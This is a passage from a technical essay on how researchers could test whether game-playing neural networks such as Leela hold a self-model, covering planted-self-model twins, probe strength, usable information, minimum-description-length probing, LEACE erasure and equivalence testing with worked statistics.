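Using all four scores accounts for the possibility that one network's activations are generally easier to read, or that one network's mistakes are generally easier to predict.

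An advantage wouldn't prove that either network has a self-model. Suppose A makes mistakes because its middle layers fail to encode bishops on long diagonals. A probe on A's activations could learn to predict a mistake when a bishop is missing from them. The probe would then be detecting the cause of the mistake, although nothing in A represents A's weakness.

Finding no advantage counts against privileged information, but it can mislead. Two networks with the same design and training data may have the same weaknesses. If both had learned to represent these weaknesses, each one's self-model would also predict the other's mistakes, and the advantage would disappear. B should therefore have a different design or different training data, so that the two networks often make mistakes in different positions.

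### Planting a self-model in a twin

Failing to find a self-model is weak evidence that the network lacks one unless the probes can detect a self-model when it is there. Researchers can check this by training a second version of the network with a self-model built in, then running the same probes on it.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, describe a way to do this. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training reduced the quantity

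L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (â − a)²

where L_c is the classification error, a is an activation, â is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of activations predicted. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction â or by making the activation a easier to predict. If an activation were always 0.5, for example, the network could predict it perfectly while representing nothing of interest. Premakumar and colleagues found that the self-predicting networks were simpler by two measures, one based on the spread of their weights and the other on an estimate of how many parameters they effectively use. Accuracy on the main task mostly changed little, but it collapsed in the smallest networks when self-prediction counted too heavily in the loss.

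The twin therefore differs from the original network in more than having a self-model. Its mistakes might be easier to decode just because the whole network is simpler. A third network, trained to predict the activations of some other, fixed network, would help test this, because it would have a similar extra task that doesn't involve predicting itself.

The planted self-model must also match the claim being tested. Predicting activations concerns the network's own computation, so for the chess test the twin should learn to predict its own mistakes instead. For the Sokoban test, the twin could learn to predict whether it would still solve a level after losing a tick. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a similar method, training a network to predict how interventions on its internal structure will affect its functioning.

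The twin should also use its prediction, because a self-model has to predict or adjust the system's behaviour. The chess twin might have the option of calling an external search before it moves, at a small cost. If it expects to make a mistake with probability q, and search would prevent the mistake, calling the search pays off when

q × (cost of a mistake) > cost of the search

If the twin loses 0.5 points for a mistake and 0.05 for a search, it should call the search whenever q is above 10%. Training would then reward the twin for estimating its own reliability.

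The researchers should remove any output trained to report the self-model before they probe the twin, and they should plant self-models of several strengths and formats. If the twin learns its self-model through a linear output, a linear probe on the same layer is almost guaranteed to find it. That success would be weak evidence that the probe could find a self-model that arose in some other form.

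### How strong should the probe be?

A simple probe makes a positive result more convincing, but for a negative one the danger is that the probe is too weak.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictors that will use it. For a class of predictors V, activations X and label Y, the usable information is

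I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The surprise of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve with access to the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and always 60% confident, reduces the average surprise to 0.971 bits, so it gains 0.029 bits of information about the label from the activations.

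Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the ordinary mathematical sense, the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them. But they contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code. Decoding makes the information usable but adds no new information. A network's later layers can likewise make information usable that a probe can't read from earlier layers, so a study has to test every layer to show that the network has no self-model.

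After its first five layers, Leela has ten more that process the resulting activations. If a probe is much weaker than those ten layers, its failure does not show that they can't use the information. Researchers could build a probe of similar strength by copying the ten layers, giving the copy a new output for predicting mistakes and retraining it. If this probe also failed, it would be harder to argue that the original layers were using a self-model in the same activations. However, the probe might fail only because training did not find a solution that exists.

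Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating how much information a whole class of probes can use. The bound includes a term that grows with the complexity of the class. Even without that term, the margin of error is about 0.18 bits at 95% confidence, given 10,000 examples and probabilities kept between 10% and 90%. A probe with constant confidence would need to be right about 74% of the time to use that much information, so the bound is too loose to rule out a faint signal. The usual confidence interval for accuracy on new positions is much narrower, but it covers only the trained probe, not every probe in the class.

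The amount of training data matters too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A pattern that the probe learns from few examples starts saving bits early.

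This measure can distinguish real structure from memorisation when accuracy doesn't. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe correctly predicted 93.7% of the real grammatical tags and 96.3% of the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the random tags seemed better encoded. But sending the real tags took 173,000 bits, while sending the random tags took 302,000.

Sending 10,000 balanced mistake labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits. If a probe on the activations doesn't lower that total, it has found no useful regularity with the data available. The researchers should also check how accuracy changes from block to block. If it is still rising at the end, a larger dataset might reveal a signal, so it is too early to report a negative result.

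### What erasure guarantees

Researchers can also remove a label's linear trace from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula for removing the trace with the smallest possible change to the activations. The formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that vary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, it removes at most one direction.

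Afterwards, the average activations are the same for mistakes as for correct moves. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The losses usually used to train probes, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose an activation is 0 for every correct move and either 1 or −1, equally often, for mistakes. Its average is 0 in both cases, so the method erases nothing. A nonlinear probe that ignores the sign can still identify every mistake.

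The guarantee also doesn't cover every way of scoring a linear probe. Suppose an activation is −1 for three quarters of mistakes and 3 for the rest, and 1 for three quarters of correct moves and −3 for the rest. Both averages are again 0, yet the rule "negative means mistake" is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a common score for how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones.

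Differences can also cancel out across kinds of position. If mistakes raise an activation in tactical positions and lower it by the same amount in quiet ones, its overall average may be the same with and without mistakes, even though the activation is informative within each kind of position. Researchers would need to run the erasure separately for each kind.

Even with these limits, erasure can test whether the network uses a faint signal. Later layers may recompute what an earlier edit removed, so Belrose and colleagues also apply their method to each layer in turn. When they erased grammatical tags from every layer of one version of the language model LLaMA, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on linear information about grammar.

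The equivalent experiment on the chess twin would erase its predictions of its own mistakes and check whether it still called the search at the right moments. If erasing a faint signal in the original network had no effect on any behaviour that a self-model should guide, that would suggest the network doesn't use the linear form of the signal. A signal that the network doesn't use is not a self-model, even if a probe can decode it. However, the network might use a nonlinear version of the same information. Belrose and colleagues expect that no method can remove every nonlinear trace without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

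### A worked example

Suppose researchers have built a test set of 10,000 chess positions, half of them with mistakes, with the two halves matched for difficulty and top-move probability. They have also trained twins of the network with planted self-models of different strengths. The probe is right 56% of the time on the twin with the weakest self-model that still affects when the twin calls the search. Before probing the original network, the researchers set a threshold of 53% to allow for a natural self-model that is somewhat harder to read than the planted one.

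The probe on the original network is right in 5,060 positions, or 50.6%. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.5 percentage points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 49.6% to 51.6%.

The interval includes 50%, so the result is consistent with guessing, but that alone is weak evidence that the signal is absent. With only 400 positions, the same accuracy would have an interval from about 45.7% to 55.5%, which also includes 50% but leaves room for a signal almost as strong as the one in the twin. The stronger evidence in the larger study is that the whole interval lies below 53%. This approach, called equivalence testing, checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. It works only if the researchers choose the threshold before they see the result.

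The calculation treats the positions as independent. If they came from 500 games with 20 positions each, and results within a game had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. The interval would widen to between 48.9% and 52.3%, still below the threshold.

The researchers need to test every layer with several kinds of probe, and every interval has to stay below its threshold. They also need the comparison with network B, and must set a limit in advance on how large an advantage A's own activations can have.

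How much should such a result change one's mind? Suppose the method detects 90% of planted self-models and gives a correct negative 95% of the time when there is none. Someone who starts out thinking a self-model is as likely as not should, after a negative result, put the probability at

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

The 90% figure comes from planted self-models, and a self-model that arose by itself might be harder to find. So the 10% figure applies only to self-models that resemble the planted ones.

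In positions like those tested, the network therefore probably has no representation of its own mistakes as strong and as readable as the weakest useful one in the twins. It may still represent its location, its future moves or its own computation. The result also doesn't cover constant facts, or information in a form too complex for the probes. Byrnes's oracle must give itself no special status anywhere in its world model, so showing that it meets this requirement would take many other results besides this one.

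### Reading the weights instead

A full account of what a network's weights compute would avoid many of these problems. Researchers would not have to guess the right label in advance, and they could find facts that stay constant as well as facts that vary. If they explained every component and found that none represented the network itself, they could conclude that the network had no self-model without having to infer it from a failed search.

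Of the game-playing networks, the Sokoban network comes closest to this, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account of it as partial. They could not label 21 of its 96 channels. Their other labels are approximate, so a channel that mostly marks box routes could also carry something else. The unlabelled channels would be a sensible place to start probing for the effects of a lost tick, because they are the largest gap in the account of the weights and the two methods could be combined there.

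Byrnes hoped to avoid the search by designing a system that could not acquire a self-model. Programmers would label some variables as world model and others as self-knowledge, and keep the two separate. They could check this separation in ordinary code, where they decide what each variable is for. Nobody assigns those roles in a trained network, so it could still learn about itself through training even if its own records were kept out of its input. AlphaZero's value head, for example, learns from the results of AlphaZero's own games.
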